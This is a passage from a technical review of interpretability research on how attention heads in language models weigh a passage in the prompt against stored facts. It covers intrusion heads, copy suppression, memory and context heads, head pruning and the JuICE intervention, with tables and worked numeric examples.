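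Other heads, in the middle layers, attend to suitable answers in the context. They gave unrelated text only about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for the correct answer in a relevant sentence. With unrelated text in the context, the correct answer's logit still often fell, although in Qwen the short irrelevant sentences raised it on average.

To find heads involved in the loss, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an intrusion score:

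intrusion score = average of *a* × max(0, *b* − *c*)

Here *a* is the share of the head's attention from the last position that goes to the irrelevant text, *b* is the head's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit without that text, and *c* is the same contribution with it. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to the sentence about computers, and its contribution to Berlin's logit falls from 1.0 to 0.7. The head scores 0.12 on that prompt, but would have scored zero if its contribution had risen.

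The 20 highest-scoring heads in each model, the intrusion heads, are mostly in the last third of the layers, except in GPT-2 XL. The information they read from the irrelevant text promotes words such as "computers" and has almost no direct effect on Berlin. Berlin loses support because the same heads contribute less from the rest of the prompt, including the question. This may be partly due to dilution, since a head's attention weights add up to one and attention to the extra text leaves less for everything else. Consistent with this, neutral filler of the same length caused much of the same loss.

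Kukreja and colleagues then ranked heads by how well they use a helpful sentence such as "Germany's capital city is Berlin". The top 20 heads on this retrieval measure included 3 of the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama, 5 in Mistral, 6 in Qwen, 5 in Pythia and 3 in GPT-2 XL. Two random sets would share fewer than one head on average, so the groups are related but mostly different. In Llama, none of the 20 intrusion heads was among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues had published for capitals. This is weak evidence that the groups are distinct, because chance alone predicts an overlap of only 0.7 heads. The difference in depth is better evidence, since only 3 of the 36 entrainment heads are in the last third of the model.

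If intrusion heads are mostly separate from retrieval heads, blocking them should leave the retrieval heads working. Kukreja and colleagues chose about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, after excluding the strongest retrieval heads. They blocked only these heads' attention from the last position to the context and left the rest of each head working. They selected the heads on factual recall and reused them for four other tasks in all the models except GPT-2 XL. Added text lowered accuracy, and the table shows how much of that loss each intervention recovered.

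| Task | Added text | About ten heads masked | Last position restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | Irrelevant quantities in arithmetic problems | 57.3% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | One irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem | 58.5% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia paragraphs that don't support the answer | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | Irrelevant research abstracts | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| Average | | 56.9% | 97.6% |

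On HotpotQA, for instance, eight extra paragraphs cut Llama's accuracy from 68% to 18%, and the mask brought it back to 47%. Masking all of the top 20 heads, including those that also retrieve, recovered only 30.5% on average, which supports the decision to leave retrieval heads unmasked. The 57% average may be a little high. The paper's appendix gives 45.3% for PubMedQA over the conditions that have results for every intervention. Using that figure would lower the average to about 52%. The mask can also reduce accuracy. One added abstract happened to improve Pythia's accuracy on PubMedQA, and masking then lowered it by nine points.

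The last column comes from an oracle test, so called because it needs information that a working system wouldn't have. At every step of the reply, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a run without the added text. They did this at layer 30 of 32 in Llama, where that vector largely determines the next token, so we would expect almost complete recovery. The 97.6% recovery shows that nearly all the damage is reversible at that position, but it doesn't show which earlier components caused the damage.

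These results help separate two effects that behavioural tests can easily confuse. Text can weaken a model's support for the right answer, or it can lead the model to give the text's claim as its answer. A sentence about computers contains no claim about Germany's capital, so it can affect the answer "Berlin" only in the first way.

In the French example, suppose that without a passage Paris has a logit of 15 and Lyon has 8, so the gap (Lyon minus Paris) is −7. A passage about computers lowers Paris to 13, which makes the gap −5. A passage of the same length about trains to Lyon also lowers Paris to 13 but raises Lyon to 10, which makes the gap −3. The false passage, which claims that Lyon is the capital, puts Lyon at 14 and Paris at 12.5, a gap of +1.5. Of the total shift of 8.5, 2 comes from adding any text, 2 from mentioning Lyon, and 4.5 from the claim. If we compared the false passage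 only with no passage, we would attribute all 8.5 to the claim. The effects may not add up so neatly in a real model, but the two extra passages are easy controls to add.

The distinction also limits what the mask can do against planted text. Kukreja and colleagues tested the mask on irrelevant and helpful passages and designed it to preserve the model's use of helpful ones. A false sentence about the capital of France has the same form as a helpful one. The heads that look for a suitable answer attended strongly to any candidate of the right type, such as another city, even outside a sentence about capitals. A model that ignores eight irrelevant paragraphs could therefore still answer "Lyon" after reading one false sentence.

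## Reading the two answers layer by layer

Ortu and colleagues wrote 10,000 prompts like the iPhone example to see where copying and recall compete. They tracked the scores of the true and false answers layer by layer through GPT-2 small and ran a check on Pythia-6.9B. Three studies from 2025, which share one author, repeated the work. They reproduced most of the measurements but found that the prompts test recall less well than they appear to, and that the results change in a newer model.

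### What the prompts test

Each prompt follows the pattern "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", with facts from CounterFact. GPT-2 small gave the context answer (Google) a higher probability than the memory answer (Apple) in 96% of the prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%. (One sentence in the paper names the true answer as the 96% winner, but the other results show that this is a slip.)

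Ortu and colleagues meant to keep only facts that each model completes correctly without the false sentence, which would have made these rates a rough measure of susceptibility. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts and 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts met this condition. They pooled the two sets and filtered them again, which left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2. The context answer still won in 95% of these, so the mistake barely affects the reported rate.

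A more serious flaw is that the subject's name often contains the true answer, as in the dataset's "Nintendo DS Lite", a product that Nintendo makes. GPT-2 can complete such a sentence by copying from the name, so the supposed memory answer may not come from memory. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this overlap in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. The share is lower for Pythia, at 29%, probably because the larger model can recall more facts whose answers aren't in the subject's name.

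### Where the two scores appear

Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens at every position and layer. In GPT-2's early layers, the score for Google was highest at the word "Google", and the score for Apple at "iPhone". Across all the prompts, the first feed-forward layer roughly doubled the memory answer's logit at the subject of the unfinished sentence, from 0.9 to 1.93. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that early feed-forward layers add associations at the subject's position.

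These early readings are less informative than they look. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors into logits, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) note in *Copy Suppression*, a study of one of the model's attention heads. An early reading at "Google" probably favours Google partly because the lens is recovering the input word, as with Nintendo at "Nintendo DS Lite". Dotsinski and colleagues found strong readings at the subject for prompts about vehicles, where a product's name often starts with its maker's, but not for prompts about arts and entertainment. In Pythia, the memory answer scored higher at the words for the relation, such as "was developed by", than at the subject, in both the original data and the reproduction.

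Ortu and colleagues also caution that the lens can misrepresent how much a token matters in early layers. If Paris has a low score after the third layer, the model may not have recalled it yet, or it may represent the fact in a form that the unembedding doesn't detect.

Readings at the last position are more reliable in late layers, because the vectors there are closer to those the unembedding normally receives. Both answers' logits rose from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end, and the context answer's logit became clearly higher than the stored answer's after about the fifth of GPT-2's twelve layers. Logits have no absolute scale, and both may have risen partly because the logits of many tokens rose, so the increase doesn't show that recall continues at full strength alongside copying.

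### Which components open the gap

Ortu and colleagues then calculated how much each attention and feed-forward layer adds to the logit gap at the last position. The first five layers added almost nothing. In later layers, attention contributed more than feed-forward. In Dotsinski and colleagues' reproduction, the largest contributions from a single layer were about 1.3 logits for attention and 0.7 for feed-forward.

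Much of attention's contribution comes from a few heads. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so L9H6 is head 6 in layer 9, the tenth layer. L9H6 and L9H9 together supplied 65% of their layer's contribution to the context answer's lead. L10H7 and L11H10, in the last two layers, supplied about 70% of all the contributions that reduced that lead.

L10H7 and L11H10 read mainly from "Google" rather than "iPhone", and Apple gains mainly because they lower the score of Google. On average, they lowered the context answer's logit by 1.13 and 1.05, and they added less to the memory answer than was typical for their layers. When Ortu and colleagues switched both heads off, the share of memory answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

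To test this further, Ortu and colleagues made the two heads' attention from the last position to the false answer five times as large. This changed only two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values, but it raised the share of memory answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%. As a control, Campregher and colleagues strengthened random heads from the same layers of GPT-2. With multipliers of up to ten, the model mostly kept giving the context answer.

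Suppose Lyon has a logit of 14 and Paris 13, after the two heads have already lowered Lyon's logit by 1. If the heads' effect grows in proportion to their attention, multiplying that attention by five lowers Lyon's logit by 4 more, to 10. Paris is now ahead of Lyon, although its logit hasn't changed. But if a third word has a logit of 13.5, the model outputs that word instead.

With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of the prompts where the subject's name hinted at it, but in only 23% of the prompts without a hint. In 45% of the prompts without a hint, it output a third word instead of either answer. In Pythia, the intervention raised the share of true answers in prompts without a hint from about 30% to about 40%. The 50% figure for GPT-2 therefore overstates how well the intervention brings back stored facts.

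### Whether these heads defend facts

Ortu and colleagues describe L10H7 and L11H10 as supporting the factual mechanism. McDougall and colleagues had already given L10H7 a more general role that has nothing to do with truth, which they call copy suppression. It has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
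2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which helps the right word, "war".

The evidence comes partly from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated what L10H7 writes when it attends to each token in the vocabulary. For 85% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. They also calculated which token the head matches most strongly when the model is about to predict a given token. For 96% of tokens, it was that same token.

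McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed on ordinary web text. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect, using complete removal of that effect as the baseline. Evidence this broad is rare for a single component, but it covers one head in one small model. They also found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia models.

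Copy suppression also complicates ablation. If a researcher switches off a head that copies Lyon, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, so Lyon's score falls by less than the copying head had contributed. On a task where GPT-2 completes a sentence with one of two names, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of this kind of self-repair to heads L10H7 and L11H10.

The two accounts make different predictions when the passage is true. If the prompt says that Apple developed the iPhone, for example, strengthening the heads should make "Apple" less likely if they suppress any copied token, but not if they act only against falsehoods.

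Campregher and colleagues tested this by replacing the false answer in every prompt with the true one. The share of true answers fell steadily as they strengthened the heads. In GPT-2 it dropped below 90% with a multiplier of five and below 70% with a multiplier of ten. In Pythia it also dropped below 70% with a multiplier of ten, and the wrong replies were mostly words such as "the" or "also". The researchers conclude that the heads suppress copying in general.

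Most answers stayed correct, but the heads may still suppress the right answer when the prompt is true. Copying and recall then both raise the logit for Paris, so the heads have to lower it much further before another word overtakes it. If Paris has a logit of 17 and the next word has 11, subtracting 4 still leaves Paris first. The true answer's logit would be a more sensitive measure here than the share of correct replies.

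Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed that the competition in GPT-2 takes place mostly in later layers and depends on a small set of heads. But they reach a different conclusion about the heads that favour the memory answer, describing them as copy regulators that penalise copying false information and reward copying true information. Strengthening several of these heads together raised accuracy by more than expected from their separate effects, and weakening the copying heads raised it further.

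The two conclusions conflict, and I would not treat the matter as closed.

The weights are evidence for general suppression, since L10H7 lowers the score of almost any token it attends to. However, McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain precisely when the head becomes active or how strongly. It could still give facts an advantage if it attended less to true answers. The second step of copy suppression suggests that it would attend more to them, because Paris should be predicted more strongly, and so suppressed more, when copying and recall both support it.

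Two models might copy equally well and know the same facts, yet one might accept planted falsehoods more readily because it suppresses copied words less strongly. If this suppression applies whether the copied text is true or false, the more resistant model would also be less likely to accept a passage that correctly updates an old fact.

### Other wordings and subjects

Campregher et al. and Dotsinski et al. both changed the wording of the GPT-2 prompts to see how much depends on the repeated sentence. The table omits the opening word "Redefine", and its totals include replies that match neither answer.

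| False statement | Text to complete | Memory answers | With attention multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone was developed by Google. | iPhone was developed by | 4% | 50% |
| iPhone was developed by Google. | Consider iPhone. It was developed by | 6% | 62% |
| Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google. | iPhone was developed by | 22% | 77% |
| Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google. | Consider iPhone. It was developed by | 0.5% | 29% |
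| iPhone was developed by Google. | What company developed iPhone? Answer: | 50% | 64% |

The last row comes from Dotsinski and colleagues, who used a different selection of facts, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, asking a question raised the share of memory answers about as much as strengthening the two heads did with the original wording. Much of the 96% is therefore due to the repeated sentence. In Pythia, the question format reversed the original result, giving the memory answer a higher average logit than the context answer.

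The opening word had a smaller effect. Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave the memory answer 5.0% of the time after "Redefine", 6.4% after "Assess", 3.4% after "Fact Check" and 1.9% after "Review". Asking this small base model to check the claim evidently did little to make it do so.

How often a model gives the memory answer also depends on the choice of false answer. Ortu and colleagues sorted their prompts by how similar the true and false answers are in meaning, and found more memory answers when the two were alike. For very similar pairs, Pythia gave the memory answer almost 45% of the time, compared with 30% overall. Two studies could therefore report different rates for the same model just because one used false answers that were less similar to the true ones.

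Results also varied by subject. Over half of the original GPT-2 prompts are about vehicles or about computers and electronics. When Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened L10H7 and L11H10, memory answers outnumbered context answers only in those two categories and in internet and telecoms. Product names that contain the maker's name probably explain much of this, though different heads may also matter for different subjects.

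Campregher and colleagues found good evidence of such differences in Pythia. One head, L24H5, favours the context answer when the answer is a place and the memory answer when it is a language. Its average contribution to the gap between the two answers is only 0.03 logits over the whole dataset, so a search based on averages would miss it, although it has a large effect on individual prompts. In GPT-2, the main heads varied in strength between categories, but each consistently favoured either the context answer or the memory answer. The type of answer mattered much more than the type of subject.

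### A newer model, and longer passages

Dotsinski and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, which is close to Pythia-6.9B in size and also has 32 layers. The lens showed almost no change in either answer's score for the first 15 layers, and the attention and feed-forward layers contributed little until about layer 23. Roughly half of each answer's final logit appeared in the last layer.

In Llama, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the context answer, while support for the memory answer was spread over several heads. Switching off the context head, or multiplying the attention of the two strongest memory heads by five, raised the share of memory answers from 15% to 22% at most. Llama may use more heads to choose between the answers, or the lens may miss the heads that matter. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell which, and suggest trying the tuned lens.

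Causal tracing and attention knockout avoid this problem because they measure changes in the model's output. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) used both methods on Llama and Phi models answering factual questions with a passage in the prompt. They found that the last position received little information from the subject of the question and much more from informative words in the passage. They called this a shortcut and concluded that the models make minimal use of stored knowledge when a passage is available.

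*Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports the same pattern for Llama-2 and Phi-2 on more than 1,200 known facts. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token, the site Meng and colleagues had linked to recall, had less effect when the prompt included a passage. Information instead reached the prompt's last position from the answer's position in the passage. GPT-4 wrote these passages, so they may be cleaner than the text a real search returns.

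The model may still be recalling the fact even if restoring the subject has a weaker effect. When the passage contains the answer, the model can copy it despite the noise added to the subject, so restoring the subject improves the prediction less. The shortcut also appeared in factually correct predictions, which shows that copying can be enough when the passage is right, but a false passage would also have to outweigh any support the weights still give to the true answer.

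## Removing, scaling and patching attention heads

Ortu and colleagues changed how strongly two heads attended to the false answer. Researchers can also scale a head's output without changing its attention, or remove the head altogether. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) scaled the outputs of single heads in Pythia and GPT-2 models and found one head with a very large effect on answers about capital cities.

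### Scaling one head

The prompts name a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for Poland's capital. Pairing each country with other countries' capitals gave 62,992 prompts. The model answered in a full sentence, which counted as a context answer if it contained London and as a memory answer if it contained Warsaw. The model may not have known the capitals of some countries in the set, so the rates of context and memory answers don't measure how often context overrides a fact the model knows.

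Yu and colleagues first calculated how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b adds directly to the logit gap, which they call head attribution. They applied the unembedding to each head's output on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from the passage and half from memory. The heads' contributions varied between batches of prompts, but some heads consistently favoured one answer. The researchers then scaled these heads and kept the memory head and the context head with the largest effects.

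Scaling multiplies a head's output by a number, α. The head works normally when α is 1 and has no effect when α is 0. When α is negative, the head subtracts what it would normally add. The best value for the memory head, L15H7, was −0.7, which has a stronger effect than ablating the head. For example, suppose the head normally contributes −2.0 to the gap. Ablating it would raise the gap by 2.0, but setting α to −0.7 would change its contribution to +1.4 and raise the gap by 3.4.

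With L15H7 reversed in this way, context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% (88% in the paper's abstract) and memory answers fell from 43% to 4%. The model normally answered from memory more often for countries that were common in its training data, but this pattern disappeared. Strengthening the same head to push the model towards memory worked much less well, raising memory answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention alone may not be enough, since feed-forward layers also help to recall facts.

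The reversal also changed how the model worded its replies. Before it, 13% of replies began with "The capital of" and the country's name. Afterwards 91% did, and 92% of those gave the context answer. For example, the model had first named Antigua and Barbuda as its own capital, but after the reversal it repeated the prompt's false sentence, which names Tirana. Once a reply starts with the same words as the false sentence, an induction head can copy the rest. Some of the rise in context answers may therefore come from the new wording rather than from weaker support for the stored answer.

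Yu and colleagues also examined L15H7's weights and found that many of the words it tends to promote are geographical, such as Italy, Naples, Greece and Athens. They concluded that the head supplies geographical information and doesn't favour truth in general. This fits the results on CounterFact, which covers many subjects, where scaling the same heads in the same way made both memory answers and context answers less common. However, a second head, L11H11, had a similar effect on answers about capitals even though its weights showed no clear theme.

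*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, a 2024 study of GPT-2 small, describes two heads that contribute to recall in different ways. L9H8 can map a country to its capital and is inactive in other tasks. L10H0 can't do this by itself, but it strengthens answers that already have strong support, across a variety of tasks. A head like L10H0 might strengthen Paris in one prompt and Lyon in another, depending on which already had more support.

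### Path patching

Head attribution counts only what a head writes directly to the final scores. Ordinary patching counts everything that follows from changing a head, including how later heads respond. Path patching, which *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) sets out formally, lets a researcher choose which of these routes to include. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used it to look for memory heads and context heads. For the French example, their search for context heads would work as follows:

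1. Run the prompt with the false sentence about Lyon and record every head's output.
2. Replace "Lyon" with a placeholder for an unknown word, run the prompt again, and record the outputs.
3. Run the original prompt once more. Give the head under test its output from step 2, and hold every other head at its output from step 1.

The head's score is how far the context answer's lead falls between the original run and the last run, averaged over many prompts. If Lyon leads by 1.5 in the original run and trails by 0.5 in the last one, the head scores 2.0 on that prompt. To score heads for the memory answer, Jin and colleagues instead replaced the country's name in both the passage and the question and measured the memory answer's lead. The model could still copy Lyon but no longer had the country's name to recall Paris from.

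Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route that passes through them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) still recomputed the feed-forward layers, so its scores included the response of those layers. *The Same But Different* (2024) cautions that path patching alone identifies important heads but doesn't explain what they do.

### Memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues examined how information reaches the last position in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J before trying to change any answers. They used only capitals the model could recall. Information about the question arrived first, and then attention in the middle and later layers brought in the competing answers.

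Researchers took prompts that contained a false sentence about a country and a city, but that the model still answered from memory, and blocked the last position's attention to different words. Blocking attention to the false city made the memory answer more probable, as expected. Blocking attention to the country's name in the same sentence made it less probable. The false sentence therefore also helps recall by repeating the subject from which the model retrieves the true answer.

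When the prompt had a sentence naming the true capital before the false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it copied that answer from the prompt instead of recalling it. This confirms that when a behavioural test supplies passages for both answers, a correct answer doesn't show that the model recalled the fact.

Jin and colleagues then scored each head by how sensitive the memory answer and the context answer were to its output. They called the top 5% for the memory answer memory heads and the top 5% for the context answer context heads, which gave about 60 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads in each group. Both groups were mostly in the middle and later layers. The words that memory heads promoted most strongly were much more often the memory answer, and those that context heads promoted most strongly were more often the context answer.

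These first scores relied on gradients, which estimate the effect of a very small change and can mix one head's influence with that of others. The researchers therefore switched to path patching for their intervention, PH3. PH3 makes a model use its memory more by zeroing the outputs of the heads that most reduce the memory answer's lead. It makes the model use the passage more by zeroing the outputs of the heads that most reduce the context answer's lead. Removing about 5% of heads usually worked best.

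### What pruning changed

The test covered eight models from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Pruning heads to favor memory raised the average share of memory answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and pruning heads to favor context raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The widely quoted gains of 44.0% and 38.5% are these differences in percentage points, so the first doesn't mean that the heads account for 44% of recall. Both gains were measured on the same set of capitals used to select the heads.

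Jin and colleagues reused the heads on other relations and on longer documents that GPT-3.5 had written about capitals. The first row of the table gives the averages they reported. The other rows are averages of their results for each model.

| Test set | Memory answers, before and after pruning for memory | Context answers, before and after pruning for context |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, one false sentence | 49.7% → 93.7% | 50.3% → 88.8% |
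| Capitals, longer documents | 62.3% → 88.2% | 39.6% → 69.2% |
| Official languages | 27.2% → 71.2% | 72.7% → 86.7% |
| Country of a city | 37.5% → 54.7% | 62.5% → 87.6% |
| Continent of a country | 28.4% → 54.9% | 71.5% → 79.5% |

The memory figures for longer documents leave out OPT-2.7B, whose published values for memory and context answers appear to be swapped.

Jin and colleagues conclude that PH3 finds universal memory heads and context heads. The averages support some transfer, but the effect varies widely between models. Pruning to favor memory raised LLaMA2-13B's rate of memory answers about official languages from 1.6% to 71.2%, but raised Pythia-6.9B's rate about countries only from 41.3% to 41.8%. On continents, pruning OPT-1.3B to favor context had the opposite of the intended effect, cutting its context answers from 80.8% to 44.1%. More than half of its replies then matched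 neither answer. All four relations are also geographical, so the results give little evidence about whether the heads would matter for book authors or company founders.

For comparison, the researchers told the models to ignore the passage and answer from memory. This often made them answer from memory less. On questions about capitals, GPT-2 XL's share of answers from memory fell from 59.2% to 12.5%. These are mostly older base models with little training in following instructions, but the result shows that pruning can increase answers from memory even when instructions don't.

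Pruning for context also helped three smaller models find answers in real retrieved passages. Pruning alone raised their average score by 4.8 points. Jin and colleagues report a gain of 6.2 points, but this matches the results for pruning combined with an instruction to use the passage. They acknowledge that the heads they remove may have other functions and that they didn't test how pruning affects the models' general abilities.

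### Why removal is hard to predict

An example with invented numbers shows how removing a head can go wrong. Suppose Lyon has a logit of 14.0 and Paris 12.5, so the gap is +1.5 and Lyon's share of their combined probability is 82%. One head contributes +2.0 to the gap. If we remove it and nothing else changes, the gap becomes −0.5 and Lyon's share falls to 38%.

We can't tell from the +2.0 how much the head added to each answer's logit. It might have added 3.0 to Lyon and 1.0 to Paris. Removing it would then leave Lyon at 11.0 and Paris at 11.5. If a third word had a logit of 11.8, the model would output that word instead of either the context answer or the memory answer. In another prompt, the same head might add 1.0 to Lyon and 2.0 to Paris, and removing it would raise Lyon relative to Paris.

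Removing a head can also change what later heads do. In an invented example, head A writes information that head B, in a later layer, uses to find Lyon. If A is removed, B attends to "France" instead and supports Paris. Everything else in the model contributes −1.5.

| Heads removed | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Gap | Lyon's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 | 82% |
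| A | 0 | −1.0 | −2.5 | 8% |
| B | +2.0 | 0 | +0.5 | 62% |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 18% |

Removing either head A or head B lowers Lyon's share, but removing both leaves it higher than removing A alone does. Path patching holds B fixed, so it would give A a score of 2.0, although removing A lowers the gap by 4.0. Self-repair, such as the copy suppression in GPT-2 small, is a similar response in the opposite direction.

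### Heads that change role

Li and colleagues found both problems in Gemma-2b, using world capitals from ParaConflict. They first switched off the attention part, the feed-forward part or the whole of each layer in turn. Removing almost any of them made the memory answer less probable when the prompt had no passage, but more probable when it had a fluent supporting passage. With a bare false sentence, some removals made the memory answer more probable and others made it less probable. Across the 26 layers, only six attention parts and one feed-forward part had the same helpful effect for all three kinds of prompt.

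This pattern is weaker evidence of changing roles than it seems. With a supporting passage, the memory answer started at a probability of only 3%, so it had little room to fall. With no passage, it had much less room to rise, because the researchers kept only capitals the model knew. Damage to almost any part of a model could push both values towards the middle. Changes in the logit gap would be easier to interpret.

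The results for single heads are more convincing. Li and colleagues selected the four heads whose removal most helped the context answer when the passage was a bare false sentence. Jin and colleagues would call these memory heads, but Li and colleagues label them context heads. The table shows how removing each one changed the two answers' probabilities, in percentage points.

| Head | Context answer, bare sentence | Memory answer, bare sentence | Context answer, supporting passage | Memory answer, supporting passage |
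|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| L15H6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| L9H3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| L13H5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

L8H0 and L15H6 kept their role, but L9H3 and L13H5 switched from supporting the memory answer to supporting the context answer. The switch is hard to explain by saying the probabilities had little room to change, because removing L8H0 and L15H6 could still raise the context answer's probability.

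The two prompts differ in several ways. The supporting passage repeats the false city several times, adds invented details and ends with a question, whereas the other prompt is one false sentence followed by the start of the same sentence. We can't tell which difference caused the heads to switch, or whether a slight rewording would also make them switch. Campregher and colleagues also found a head in Pythia whose role changed, in that case with the type of answer.

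Li and colleagues also removed several heads together. With a supporting passage, the most effective removal of a single head raised the memory answer's probability from 3% to 12%. Removing more of the top-ranked heads raised it to 24%, but with about ten removed it fell back to 14%, even though removing each of these heads alone had raised it.

They call this superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, and use the name for two related claims. The first is that a head's role depends on its input, which these experiments support directly. The second is that a single head can support both answers at once. The table can't show this, because each removal raised one answer's probability and lowered the other's. Probabilities must sum to one, so a head could raise both logits and still appear to favour only one answer.

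### A head that does both jobs

To show how one head could support both answers, Li and colleagues mathematically analysed a very small transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers. It has to learn both to recall the right answer for a subject and to perform induction, which means repeating the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word.

The first head copies information about each token into the next position. The second head looks for two things, known subjects and words that follow the trigger. Its output matrix also does two things, turning subjects into their answers and copying other words unchanged. A prompt that contains both a subject and a word to copy therefore makes this one head support both answers. The context answer wins if

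*e*^*C*₁ × *C*₃ > *e*^*C*₂ × *C*₄

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ set how strongly the second head attends to the word to copy and to the subject. *C*₃ and *C*₄ set how strongly it then writes the copied word and the recalled answer.

For an invented example, suppose the head gives 30% of its attention to "Lyon" and 15% to "France", and writes each answer with a strength of 10. Lyon then gets a logit of 3.0 and Paris gets 1.5, so the gap is +1.5. If more training on the fact raised the strength for Paris from 10 to 24, its logit would be 3.6, higher than Lyon's. This is consistent with the finding by Yu and colleagues that models more often answer from memory about common countries.

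Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with these weights can solve both tasks, so one head can do both jobs. They also show that ordinary training can produce the second head, but only in a simplified version where the first layer already works and the model's vectors don't overlap. The proof doesn't show that the heads in Gemma or Llama work this way, especially since feed-forward layers contribute to recall in those models.

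The small model also explains how the hypothetical heads A and B could behave as they did. The second head needs the first head's output to find the word to copy. Without that output, it can still find the subject and recall the answer associated with it. A researcher who labelled both as context heads and removed them would also remove the model's only way of recalling the fact.

### Running the model twice

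Li and colleagues designed an intervention called JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to avoid both problems. It first identifies heads that keep the same role across contexts. It scales every head up and down on only four examples and measures how the probability of the desired answer changes with no passage, with a bare false sentence and with a supporting passage. It discards heads that have a harmful effect in any of these cases and keeps the 5 or 10 best for scaling up and for scaling down.

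JuICE then runs the model twice on each prompt. In the first run, it saves the outputs of the chosen heads. In the second, it adds a multiple of each saved output to the head's new output. A negative multiple pushes the model away from what the head supported in the first run, even if the other interventions change the head's behaviour in the second.

For the invented heads A and B, suppose the multiple is −1. In the second run, A produces +2.0 and JuICE subtracts the saved +2.0, leaving 0. B no longer receives A's information, so it produces −1.0, and JuICE subtracts the saved +1.0, leaving −2.0. Everything else contributes −1.5, so the gap becomes −3.5 and Lyon's share falls to 3%, compared with 18% when both heads are removed.

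Li and colleagues compared JuICE with pruning on six base models and six kinds of facts, including athletes' sports, book authors and company headquarters. For both methods, they chose the heads using facts about world capitals. Without an intervention, the models gave the true answer to 11% to 32% of questions after a false sentence alone, and to less than 2% after a passage supporting the false claim. The table shows the percentage of true answers with each intervention. "One run" scales the same heads as JuICE without saving their outputs first.

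| Model | No passage or intervention | Bare sentence, pruning | Bare sentence, JuICE | Supporting passage, pruning | Supporting passage, one run | Supporting passage, JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 78.1 | 41.1 | 75.3 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.5 | 82.0 | 82.5 | 54.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.7 | 78.1 | 84.2 | 39.2 | 73.7 | 84.7 |
| Olmo-7B | 77.0 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 66.5 |
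| Phi-2 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 50.2 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 59.8 | 64.5 | 71.8 | 43.2 | 51.6 | 63.5 |

These rates include facts that the models didn't know, so the first column is a more suitable reference point than 100%.

Pruning matched JuICE in Llama-2 and Olmo for bare sentences, the kind of prompt used to choose its heads. After a supporting passage, it did worse than JuICE in every model, as we would expect if some of its heads had changed role. Choosing heads that work for all three kinds of prompt explains part of JuICE's advantage, since even the one-run version beat pruning after supporting passages in every model. Running twice added another 3 to 21 points. However, the comparison doesn't test head selection alone, because pruning can only switch heads off, while the other two methods can also strengthen or reverse them.

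Pruning heads to favour memory can also make recall less accurate. In Gemma, it lowered accuracy without a passage from 78.1% to 61.2%, and from 73.0% to 33.3% on book authors. Some of the heads that favoured a false answer about capitals were apparently also needed to recall facts. In the other five models, average accuracy without a passage changed by at most two points.

When Li and colleagues reworded the prompts, JuICE's accuracy in Llama-3 fell from about 84% to 71% for both kinds of false passage, still far above the unaltered model's 2%. JuICE can also make models rely more on the passage, and it raised every model's average score on five tests of this ability. But on real passages with the answer replaced, three of the six models followed the passage more often with a method that compares the model's predictions with and without the passage than they did with JuICE. For either use,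 someone has to decide in advance whether to trust the passage or the model's stored facts.

### What a head's label can tell us

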